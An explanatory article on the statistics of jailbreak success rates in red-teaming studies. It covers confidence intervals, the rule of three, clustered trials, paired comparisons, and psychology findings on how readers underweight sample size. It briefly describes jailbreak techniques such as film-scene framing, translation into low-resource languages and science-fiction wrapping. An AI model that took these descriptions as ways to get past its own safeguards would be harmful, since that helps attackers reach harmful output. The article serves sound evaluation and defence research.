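# How Readers Judge Jailbreak Rates from Small Red-Teaming Studies

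## Jailbreak rates and the number of trials behind them

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find out whether attackers can make it misbehave. When the target is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, researchers often summarize the results as the share of attacks that worked. How much a reader can learn from that figure depends partly on how many attacks the researchers tried.

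Two invented reports both state that 80% of attacks succeeded, one based on four successes in five attempts and the other on 400 in 500. A reader of either could reasonably guess that the attack works 80% of the time, but the guess based on 500 attempts deserves more trust. An attack that works half of the time would still succeed at least four times in about 20% of five-attempt studies, and an attack that works 95% of the time would succeed four times or fewer about as often. Neither could plausibly produce 400 successes in 500 attempts. The reader of the five-attempt report can therefore conclude little more than that the attack works and is unlikely to be a rare fluke. The reader of the 500-attempt report can conclude that attacks of this kind, under these conditions, succeed close to 80% of the time.

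### From a set of prompts to a percentage

The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games and spread to cybersecurity and then to AI, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recounts. Few AI researchers knew it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define red-teaming broadly as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Much red-teaming looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. An example is a request for bomb-making instructions written as a scene from a film.

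A trial is one attack attempt with one recorded outcome, success or failure. The term is common in AI testing. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses it for each attempt at a task, and recommends several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. A judge, which may be a person, a simple word-matching program or another language model, decides whether the model's answer counts as a success. The attack success rate, or jailbreak rate, is the number of successful trials divided by the total number of trials.

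Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 report an attack success rate. The rates can be very high. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% when a jailbreak was used.

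In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three models that anyone can download (Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3). They tried every attack on each model with the same 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection of 520, using a selection that earlier researchers had cleared of near-duplicates. One attack translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and translates the answers back into English. Another wraps the request in layers of science fiction. Three judges then scored the answers. The crudest counted a success whenever an answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a language model with written instructions to score whether the answer refused and how specific and convincing it was.

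For each combination of attack, model and judge, the researchers divided the number of successful requests by 50. Pooling the three models gave 150 cases per attack. The translation attack succeeded in 144 of the 150 cases (96.0%) under the phrase-matching judge, but in 4 (2.7%) under the language-model judge. The researchers then read a set of 50 final answers that Vicuna gave to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help with the request. A reader who sees only the 96% figure would not know this, and testing more requests would not have closed the gap between the two judges.

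The 50 trials per model are 50 requests, each with one recorded outcome under each judge, however many answers the model gave. The translation attack produced four answers per request, and an attack that keeps rephrasing the request produced up to 25. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term "attack success rate" misleading because the figure usually gives the share of harmful goals that the attacker reached, with one or many tries at each. Allowing more tries can raise this share considerably. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

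Some attempts yield no clear outcome. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on testing AI applications that act on a user's behalf, points out that a timeout or a failed delivery does not show that the system resisted. Suppose eight attacks bring four successes, one refusal and three timeouts. The success rate is 80% if the researchers leave out the timeouts and 50% if they count them as failures. Judges also produce unclear cases. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants made 82 attack attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63% with the ambiguous attempts counted as failures, 76% with them left out, and 80% with them counted as successes.

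### The observed rate and the true rate

The percentage that a study publishes is its observed rate. Most readers want to know the true rate, which is the share of attacks that would succeed if researchers repeated the same kind of trial indefinitely. Nobody can observe it directly. Chouldechova and colleagues use the statistical terms "estimate" for the observed rate and "estimand" for the true rate, and compare them with a medical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive three years, that is a fact about those patients. A doctor who prescribes the treatment because of that result is making a claim about other patients, and the claim needs support beyond the 65%. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, NIST's 2026 report on statistical models draws a similar distinction for AI tests in general, between a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy across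 a wider population of similar ones.

"The same kind of trial" is an important part of that definition. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) stresses that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the judge's rule, the assumed attacker and the way the researchers picked their cases, as well as on the model. Using a different judge therefore changes the true rate being estimated.

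Even with all of that held fixed, two studies of the same attack will rarely report exactly the same figure. Differences between repeated studies that are due to chance alone are called sampling variability. For example, five tosses of a fair coin can fall in 32 equally likely orders. Five of those orders contain exactly four heads and one contains five, so there is about a 19% chance of getting at least 80% heads, even though the coin's true rate is 50%. Over 500 tosses, runs of heads and runs of tails mostly cancel out, and a share of 80% heads practically never occurs.

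A language model can respond differently to the same prompt because it normally picks each word partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave each of four small and mid-sized models 876 harmful prompts 20 times, across four settings of "temperature", which controls how random the word choice is. Depending on the model, the decision to refuse, help partly or comply changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. Some of those changes came from the differing settings, but at the highest setting alone, the decision still varied across five runs on roughly 13% to 24% of prompts. One model refused a request for harmful instructions three times, helped partly nine times and complied eight times, so a researcher who had sent it once could have recorded any of those outcomes.

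Using a language model as the judge also adds chance to the rate. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) imagine ten answers, seven clearly harmful and three so borderline that the judge in effect tosses a coin over each. The rate could then be anywhere from 70% to 100%. In their experiments, they generated each attack afresh five times. The rates lay within 20 percentage points of one another in most set-ups, but in one they spread over 50. They attribute part of that spread to a test set of only ten prompts, where one changed outcome moves the rate by ten points. One changed outcome moves the rate by 20 points in a five-trial study and by a fifth of a point in a 500-trial study. Monteuuis and colleagues observe that most attack papers nevertheless report the rate as a single number.

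### An ignored count and a missing one

Sample-size insensitivity means giving too little or no weight to the number of observations when judging how far to trust a result. A reader who is as sure about a model after 4 successful jailbreaks in 5 attempts as after 400 in 500 ignores sample size completely, while one who trusts the larger study only slightly more still gives sample size too little weight. The error is in the reader's confidence, not in estimating a rate of 80% from both studies.

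People easily confuse sample-size insensitivity with denominator neglect, in which a reader focuses on the number of successes, pays too little attention to the total, and so misjudges the size of the rate itself. Such a reader may find 30 successful attacks out of 500 more alarming than 8 out of 40, though the rates are 6% and 20%. Of the two invented reports, a reader with denominator neglect finds the one with 400 successes worse than the one with 4, while a reader who is insensitive to sample size finds them equally solid. The reader with denominator neglect can seem to understand sample size, because they give the larger study more weight, but they are responding only to the larger number of successes. Asking readers only which report is more worrying therefore reveals little about sample-size insensitivity. It helps more to ask how sure they are of each rate, or how different the result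 might be if each study were repeated.

Readers who never saw the number of trials have made neither error. If an article gives only "80% of attacks succeeded", its readers may wrongly assume a large study, but they have not ignored any information. An editor can fix the omission by printing the count, but that won't help readers who would treat "4 of 5" like "400 of 500". For them, the question is whether some other presentation works better.

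In the case between these two, a paper gives a count but leaves its meaning unclear. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the attack success rate in the literature are often ambiguous and that the published code often omits the calculation. For the translation attack described above, a writer could truthfully report 50 requests, 150 cases or 600 answers. A careful reader who took 600 as the number of trials would trust the percentage too much.

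### Broken after a few successes, robust after a few failures

Small studies can easily overstate or understate how often an attack works. If an attack has a true success rate of 30% and many research teams each try it five times on the same model, about one team in six will see three or more successes and could report that the attack works at least 60% of the time. About one team in six will see no successes and could report that the model withstood every attempt. Larsen similarly notes that a tester who tries each prompt only once may get a safe answer to a prompt that often produces a harmful one, or a harmful answer that the model hardly ever gives.

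One genuine success is enough to show that a weakness exists, and much red-teaming aims only to show that; Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as a kind of "existence proof". A developer who sees four successes in five attempts therefore has good reason to start repairs. But it is a mistake to treat that result as a measurement and conclude that attackers succeed most of the time, or that the model is weaker than a rival that was jailbroken in two of five attempts.

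The opposite mistake, calling a model robust after a few attacks fail, has no such partial justification. Even when no attack has worked, the next trial might have exposed a weakness. Nguyen and colleagues sent their 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, and the language-model judge counted no successes. They then sent each unaltered request 100 times, and an automatic scorer picked the most harmful answer to each. The same judge counted half of those answers as successes. Some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, and allowing 100 tries changes what the rate measures, so the two figures do not contradict each other. But a reader who took the 0 in 50 to mean that the model would keep refusing would have been wrong.

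Kaur compares the reading of such results to early drug approval, when regulators took the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide then led to demands for trials large enough to detect the harm in question. Developers now present red-teaming results in safety reports and press releases as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. Kaur considers the absence of a harm from a few hundred trials strong evidence if the harm would be common in an unsafe model, but very weak evidence if it would be rare even in such a model.

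It is an empirical question whether readers of jailbreak rates, including safety researchers and journalists, give too little weight to the number of trials. If they do, a second question is whether it helps to show the count beside the percentage, give a range of plausible rates, add a written warning, or use a graph. Most of the relevant experiments come from psychology and used material other than jailbreaks, so it is unclear how far their results apply to AI.

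## What a given number of trials can show

We can tell whether readers give the number of trials too little weight only if we know how much weight it deserves. We can calculate that from the number alone if the researchers ran the trials in a certain way.

### The binomial model

If every attack has the same chance p of succeeding, the probability of exactly k successes in n trials is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

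Here p is the true rate, and C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k successes can occur among n trials. C(5, 4) is 5, so an attack with a true rate of 50% succeeds in exactly four of five trials with probability 5 × 0.5⁵, or about 16%. Statisticians call this the binomial model. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) applies it to jailbreaks by treating each harmful prompt as one trial.

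The model assumes that the researchers fixed the number of trials in advance. A team that stops at its first success will tend to overstate the rate. If the true rate is 10%, such teams would report 26% on average. The model also assumes that each trial ends in either success or failure, that all trials have the same chance of success, and that the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the chance of success in another.

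Some harmful prompts work far better than others, but the assumption of equal chances still holds if researchers draw their prompts at random from a large pool. Before each draw, the chance that the next prompt will work is the average over the pool, and that average is the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its statistical treatment of AI tests on the same idea, that the questions come from a larger, unseen population. Researchers who pick their prompts by hand can't justify the assumption this way, and Beyer and colleagues complain that researchers often use a subset of a public collection without documenting how they chose it.

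### Intervals for small counts

A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. People often misread this as a 95% chance that one particular range contains the true rate, a mistake that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

The usual textbook method starts from the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the true rate. With an observed rate r = k/n, the 95% interval is

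r ± 1.96 × √( r(1 − r)/n )

This relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title), by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. 95% of that distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center.

The approximation is poor when there are few trials or when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the true rate is 95%, the observed rate can be at most five points too high but much more than five points too low, so a symmetrical bell curve fits badly. The formula also uses the observed rate in place of the unknown true rate. When all five attacks in a study succeed, r(1 − r) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. An attack with a true rate of 80% succeeds all five times in about a third of five-trial studies, and the interval then misses the true rate. With some rarer misses included,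 the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in only 67% of five-trial studies of this attack.

To measure the problem, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate too rarely at every size. Even with 100 questions, it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

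Two older methods do better. In 1927 Edwin Wilson proposed including every value of p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p itself instead of from r. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

[ r + z²/2n ± z × √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This interval never extends below 0% or above 100%, and it keeps a sensible width when every trial has the same outcome.

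Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an "exact" method in 1934, which uses the binomial formula directly. Its lower limit L is the true rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its upper limit U is the rate at which k or fewer successes would have that probability:

Σ (i = k to n) C(n, i) × Lⁱ × (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

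If there are no successes, L is 0%, and if there are no failures, U is 100%. For four successes in five trials, L is 28% and U is 99.5%. The table gives 95% intervals for several counts. The 50 of 50 is a real result that Fortune (2025) reported for the model DeepSeek R1.

| Count | Observed rate | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 17–103% | 23–88% | 15–95% |
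| 4 of 5 | 80% | 45–115% | 38–96% | 28–99.5% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 69–91% | 67–89% | 66–90% |
| 400 of 500 | 80% | 76–84% | 76–83% | 76–83% |
| 13 of 50 | 26% | 14–38% | 16–40% | 15–40% |
| 48 of 50 | 96% | 91–101% | 87–99% | 86–99.5% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 100–100% | 93–100% | 93–100% |

The Clopper–Pearson method guarantees that at least 95% of its intervals contain the true rate, but it makes many of them wider than necessary. In five-trial studies of an attack with a true rate of 80%, 99% of Clopper–Pearson intervals contain that rate, compared with 94% of Wilson intervals. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer Wilson's method, or a Bayesian one that initially treats all true rates as equally likely. Kaur asks for Clopper–Pearson intervals in reports of red-teaming tests that found nothing. The choice of method matters much less than the number of trials.

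In the three rows with an observed rate of 80%, the exact interval narrows from 71 percentage points with 5 trials to 24 points with 50 and 7 points with 500. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so ten times as many trials make an interval only about √10, or 3.2, times narrower. Halving the width takes about four times as many trials.

### When no attack succeeds

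A zero-success result has an especially simple upper limit. If the true rate is p, all n attacks fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate is hard to reconcile with the result once this probability falls below 5%, so the highest rate still left open solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small drug trials in which no patient has a given side effect. Taking logarithms gives a simpler approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the upper limit is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators recommend this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in trials.

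If 20 attacks all fail, the exact 95% upper limit on the success rate is 14% (the rule of three gives 15%), so a model against which one attack in eight succeeds could produce this result. If the true rate is 1%, all 20 attacks will fail 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), but an attacker with a few hundred attempts would very probably succeed at least once.

These limits are one-sided, meaning that the whole 5% risk of error is the risk that the true rate is above the limit. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided interval is somewhat higher (17% for 0 of 20). Papers that report an upper limit for zero successes often use two-sided intervals. *DefenseComposer* (2026), which tests defenses for AI agents, gives 8.8% for 0 successes in 40 runs. *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives 2.6% for an attack that failed in all 144 trials against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rule of three would give 7.5% and 2.1%.

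Planners can also use the equation to calculate how many attacks a study needs. Showing with 95% confidence that a true rate is below 1% takes 299 attacks that all fail, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Kaur also calculates how quickly a clean result becomes less informative as harms become rarer. If 520 prompts produce no harm, that result is about 14 times as likely under a harm rate of 0.5% as under a rate of 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely under a rate of 0.05% as under 0.1%, which is almost no evidence for the lower rate.

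A study may also record no successful attacks because its judge failed to recognize them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug studies that recorded no adverse events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients or attacks.

### Comparing two models

Suppose that all 50 attacks succeed against one model and 48 of 50 succeed against another. The first model's higher attack success rate could easily be due to chance. If the two models were equally vulnerable, the two failed attacks could have fallen anywhere among the 100 trials, and both would have fallen on the same model about half of the time. A 95% interval for the difference, which combines the two Wilson intervals, runs from a rate 4 points lower for the first model to one 13 points higher. The result is compatible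 with no difference, though it doesn't prove that the models are equally vulnerable.

If the second model had given in to only 13 of the 50 attacks, chance would not plausibly explain the difference between the models. By chance alone, all 37 failed attacks would be against the same model less than once in a trillion times. The interval for the difference would run from 59 to 84 percentage points.

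Very small studies can distinguish models only when the results are extremely lopsided. With five attacks on each model, only a gap of four or more successes would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. A result of five successes to one just meets that threshold. Equally vulnerable models would differ by at least as much as four to two about half the time.

These calculations treat the two sets of trials as independent. But researchers usually try the same prompts on both models, and a prompt that breaks one model is often more likely to break the other. A paired test accounts for this. McNemar's test, the standard one for yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the prompts that broke exactly one of the models. If the models are equally vulnerable, each of these prompts is as likely to have broken one model as the other.

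Suppose that 30 of 50 prompts break model A and 22 of the same 50 break model B. A test that ignores the pairing finds that chance would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time. But the same totals can arise in different ways:

- All 22 prompts that broke B may also have broken A. Eight prompts then broke only A and none broke only B. Eight tosses of a fair coin all land the same way less than 1% of the time, so this is good evidence that A is weaker.
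- Alternatively, 18 prompts may have broken only A and 10 only B. A split at least this uneven occurs about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

A reader who sees only "60%" and "44%" cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers have to publish the result for each prompt, or at least the number of prompts that broke only one of the models. The totals are enough when every prompt or no prompt broke one of the models, because they then determine the pairing. For example, in the comparison of 50 with 48, two prompts broke only the first model and none broke only the second. Two coin tosses land the same way half the time, so the paired test gives the same answer as before.

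Miller calls the extra precision from pairing "free" because it needs no extra trials. If the two models' scores vary equally from question to question and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance (the square of the standard error) of the estimated difference. The gain may be larger in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which paired analysis was several times more powerful (better at detecting real differences). Free software such as *evalci* (2026) now runs these comparisons.

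### Ten attempts at the same scenario

Researchers often repeat each test, which makes the number of trials harder to define. If a team writes 72 scenarios, attacks the model ten times in each, and records no success in 720 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4% if n is 720 and about 4% if n is 72. Either limit can be correct, depending on the question.

The 0.4% limit applies to the average success rate per attempt in these 72 scenarios. If someone kept attacking in the same scenarios, with each attempt starting afresh, all 720 attempts would be relevant evidence. The limit would extend to new scenarios only if all scenarios made the model equally vulnerable.

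When the result is applied to new scenarios of the same kind, each scenario counts as one trial, which succeeds if any of its ten attempts does. With 95% confidence, at most about 4% of such scenarios would yield a success within ten attempts. The success rate per attempt cannot exceed that share, so the same limit applies to it. Developers sometimes report both rates. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, covers 129 web environments with ten attempts in each, and gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one did.

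Statisticians call groups of related trials clusters. Ten attempts in one scenario tell a researcher little more than one attempt if the model almost always behaves the same way there. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity on a scale that normally runs from 0 (attempts in the same scenario are no more alike than attempts in different ones) to 1 (they always agree). With m attempts per cluster, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

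design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.1, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 380 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a rough upper limit of 0.8%. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 130, and the limit is roughly 2.3%. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only an approximation. Researchers also have to estimate ρ from other data when a run has no successes, because identical outcomes give no information about it.

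In real tests, the correction can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) analyzes 8,830 answers from Google's Gemini models to only 350 prompts. With a ρ of 0.17, the effective sample size was about 1,716, and the paper's confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times wider. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a larger pool. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu largely corrected the intervals by estimating ρ from earlier results on other questions. Jailbreak prompts have a similar structure when researchers produce many of them by rewording a few templates.

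Asking a judge to score the same answer again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same language model gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings. However many ratings researchers collect, the effective number per item cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeated ratings of the same item.

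Kaur uses Anthropic's report on Claude 2 to show why the unit of analysis matters. In that report, 4 of 328 harmful prompts produced an answer judged worse than a standard refusal. The exact interval for prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. But the testers had collected five answers to each prompt, and the report did not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur also warns that when an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply, the whole campaign is one trial.

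### What a single success proves

One genuine success refutes the claim that a model cannot be jailbroken, whether it took 5 attempts or 5,000. No number of failures can prove that claim, because it requires a true rate of exactly zero and the upper limit of 3/n is always above zero.

The success does have to be genuine. The translation attack in the previous section had a 96% success rate under a crude judge, but most of those successes produced nothing harmful. Kaur recommends reproducing the finding and stating how often the procedure raises a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 5%, a finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the harmful output by 20.

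A single success is weak evidence of how often attempts succeed. One success in 5 attempts is compatible with true rates from 0.5% to 72%, and one in 20 with rates from 0.1% to 25%. In a large test, one success can even count in a model's favor. A model with a harm rate of 1% should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, and one with a rate of 0.5% should give two or three. Kaur calculates that a single harmful answer is almost seven times as likely at the lower rate.

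According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, participants in a spring 2025 competition launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents from leading companies, and every agent broke its own rules at least once. This showed that every agent could be broken. About 62,000 attacks succeeded, or 3.4%, but that figure is an average over many attackers and targets and doesn't give the rate for any particular agent.

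A claim of robustness should state what kinds of attack were tried as well as how many. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had "held against every attack we ran". A reader who knew how many independent attacks were run could put an upper limit on the success rate of attacks of that kind, but not of better attacks. Willison (2026) discusses 6,000 failed attempts to manipulate an AI assistant. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate of such attempts below 0.05%, but Willison sees no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

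### Trials needed for a given precision

Researchers who want to measure a rate can choose the number of trials in advance. For a 95% interval that extends a margin d on either side of the observed rate, they need approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The required number of trials is largest when the true rate is 50%, so planners who know nothing about the rate use that value. They then need 97 independent trials for a margin of ten percentage points and 1,068 for a margin of three. If they expect a rate near 80% or 20%, they need about 62 trials for the ten-point margin and 683 for the three-point margin. The formula uses the normal approximation, so it is unreliable for rates very close to 0% or 100%. When trials are clustered, researchers have to multiply the result by the design effect. With ten attempts per scenario and a ρ of 0.1, the 97 trials become about 185.

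Comparing two models usually takes more trials than measuring one. Miller gives an example where the gap between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 33 points across questions. Even with a paired test, researchers would need 969 questions to detect an average gap of three points 80% of the time. Changes in rare harms are still harder to detect. Kaur calculates that researchers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

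Beyer and colleagues report that commonly used jailbreak collections contain 100 to 500 prompts and some papers test only 40 or 50 of them. For a true rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 500 prompts, 10 with 100 and 15 with 40. Studies that use a whole collection can therefore usually measure a single model's rate to within 10 points, but not to within 3.

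## How people weigh sample size when they judge evidence

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how much weight people give to the number of trials, which can be compared with the weight it deserves under the formulas in the previous section. Their participants, mostly students, judged births, coins and cards instead of jailbreaks, but the binomial model covers all four.

### The hospital problem

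Kahneman and Tversky's *Subjective probability* (1972) contains the best-known test. A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. About half of all babies are boys, but the exact share varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. Participants judge which hospital records more such days, or whether the numbers are about the same.

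In the study, 95 students were asked whether a hospital with 15 births a day or one with 45 would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, which 21 students chose, while 21 chose the larger one and 53 answered "about the same". If each baby has a 50% chance of being a boy, the smaller hospital has at least 10 boys in 15 births on about 15% of days, or about 55 days a year. The larger one has at least 28 boys in 45 births on about 7% of days, or about 25 days a year. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a review of the field, notes that researchers have since repeated the finding in several dozen studies.

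The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming. If an attack has a true success rate of 50%, a team that runs 15 trials is about twice as likely to report a rate above 60% as a team that runs 45. A reader who thinks both teams are equally likely to report such a rate has no reason to be more suspicious of a surprising rate from the smaller study.

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the error to what they called the representativeness heuristic. People judge how likely a sample is by how closely it resembles the population or process that produced it, instead of calculating the probability. A day when 60% of the babies born are boys resembles a population with 50% boys to the same degree however many births there are, so the result seems equally likely in either hospital.

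In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky asked separate groups how often regions with 10, 100 and 1,000 births a day would record various shares of boys. All three groups gave practically the same distribution. But a region with 10 births a day would record at least seven boys or at least seven girls on about a third of days, while a region with 1,000 would record less than 45% or more than 55% boys on fewer than one day in 500. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that the effect of sample size on chance variation is "apparently not part of man's repertoire of intuitions". In 2018 Benjamin, Moore and Rabin paid people for accurate answers about 10, 1,000 and one million coin flips, and again found no difference between the distributions.

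Part of this result may come from the answer categories participants were given. In the original version, the lowest category for 100 births was 0 to 5 boys. The median participant gave it a 1% chance, but the true chance is practically zero. In 1976 Olson used narrower categories, the lowest of which was "fewer than 46 boys". The median participant gave that a 3% chance, but the true chance is 18%. People seem to spread their answers over whatever categories they see. The hospital problem has no such categories, so they cannot explain the whole error.

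### Strength and weight

Psychologists in the 1960s had instead concluded that people are too cautious in drawing conclusions from evidence. Ward Edwards described two urns, one with 70% red chips and one with 30%. Someone draws eight red chips and four blue ones from an urn picked at random. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, but the correct figure is 97%. But a 1971 survey by Tversky and Kahneman found researchers too confident in small studies.

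Dale Griffin and Tversky proposed in 1992 that both errors have the same source. They distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). In a letter of recommendation, strength is the warmth of the praise and weight is the credibility of the writer. In a sample, strength is how lopsided the proportion is and weight is the number of observations. Griffin and Tversky argued that people respond mainly to strength, which would make them overconfident when a small sample gives an extreme result and underconfident when a large sample gives a moderate one.

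To test this, the researchers asked students to imagine spinning a coin on its edge. Unlike a tossed coin, a spun coin tends to favor one side because of small imperfections. The researchers told the students that this coin lands on one side three times out of five, but not which side. The students then saw 12 sets of results, such as four heads in five spins, and for each set estimated the probability that the coin favored heads. The student whose answers came closest to the correct ones won $20.

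Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the correct answers. Before any spins, the two possibilities are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each head is 1.5 times as likely if the coin favors heads (0.6/0.4), so it multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After h heads and t tails,

odds that the coin favors heads = 1.5^(h − t)

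Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters. Four heads in five spins and ten heads in 17 are both three more heads than tails, so both give odds of about 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%. The table lists all 12 samples with the median answers of 16 Stanford students, taken from a manuscript of the study in Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990).

| Heads | Share of heads | Correct probability | Median answer |
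|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 77% | 85% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| 7 of 9 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 60% | 63% |
| 6 of 9 | 67% | 77% | 67% |
| 11 of 17 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 of 17 | 59% | 77% | 59.5% |
| 19 of 33 | 58% | 88% | 60% |
| 5 of 9 | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| 9 of 17 | 53% | 60% | 54.5% |

The students were slightly overconfident about the samples of three and five spins and far too cautious about those of 17 and 33. Whenever a sample contained both heads and tails, the median answer was within four percentage points of the share of heads, so the students may have reported that share as their confidence. Three of the samples had close to 60% heads, and the median answer stayed at about 60% even as the correct probability rose from 60% to 77% and then 88%. More spins clearly made the students more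 confident only when every spin came up heads.

Griffin and Tversky also estimated how much each component counted. Since h − t equals the sample size n multiplied by (h − t)/n, the logarithm of the correct odds is proportional to weight times strength. Taking logarithms once more turns the product into a sum:

log(log odds) = constant + a × log((h − t)/n) + b × log(n)

Under Bayes' rule, strength and sample size should count equally, with a and b both equal to 1. The 1992 paper reports 0.81 for strength and 0.31 for sample size. Benjamin recalculated both weights from the published medians and got 1.02 and 0.17. He and Griffin could not work out why the figures differ, but the 1990 manuscript has 1.0 and 0.17, which supports the recalculation. Strength counted almost three times as much as sample size by the published figures, and about six times as much by the recalculated ones.

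The same benchmark applies to jailbreaks. If an attack's true success rate is either 60% or 40%, and a reader initially considers the two equally likely, four successes in five trials raise the probability of the higher rate to 77%. Thirty successes in 50 trials raise it to 98%, because successes outnumber failures by ten and the odds in favor of the higher rate become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, to 1. Yet an 80% success rate looks more convincing than a 60% one. Readers who judged these results as the students judged the coin would be about 80% sure of the higher rate after the first result and 60% sure after the second, mistaking the weaker evidence for the stronger.

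Readers seldom have just two possible rates in mind, as the rule that only the difference between successes and failures counts assumes. Under this rule, 26 successes in 49 trials are equally strong evidence as 4 in 5. For a reader who wants to know the rate itself, the larger study is much more useful, because its 95% Wilson interval runs from 39% to 66%, compared with 38% to 96% for the smaller one.

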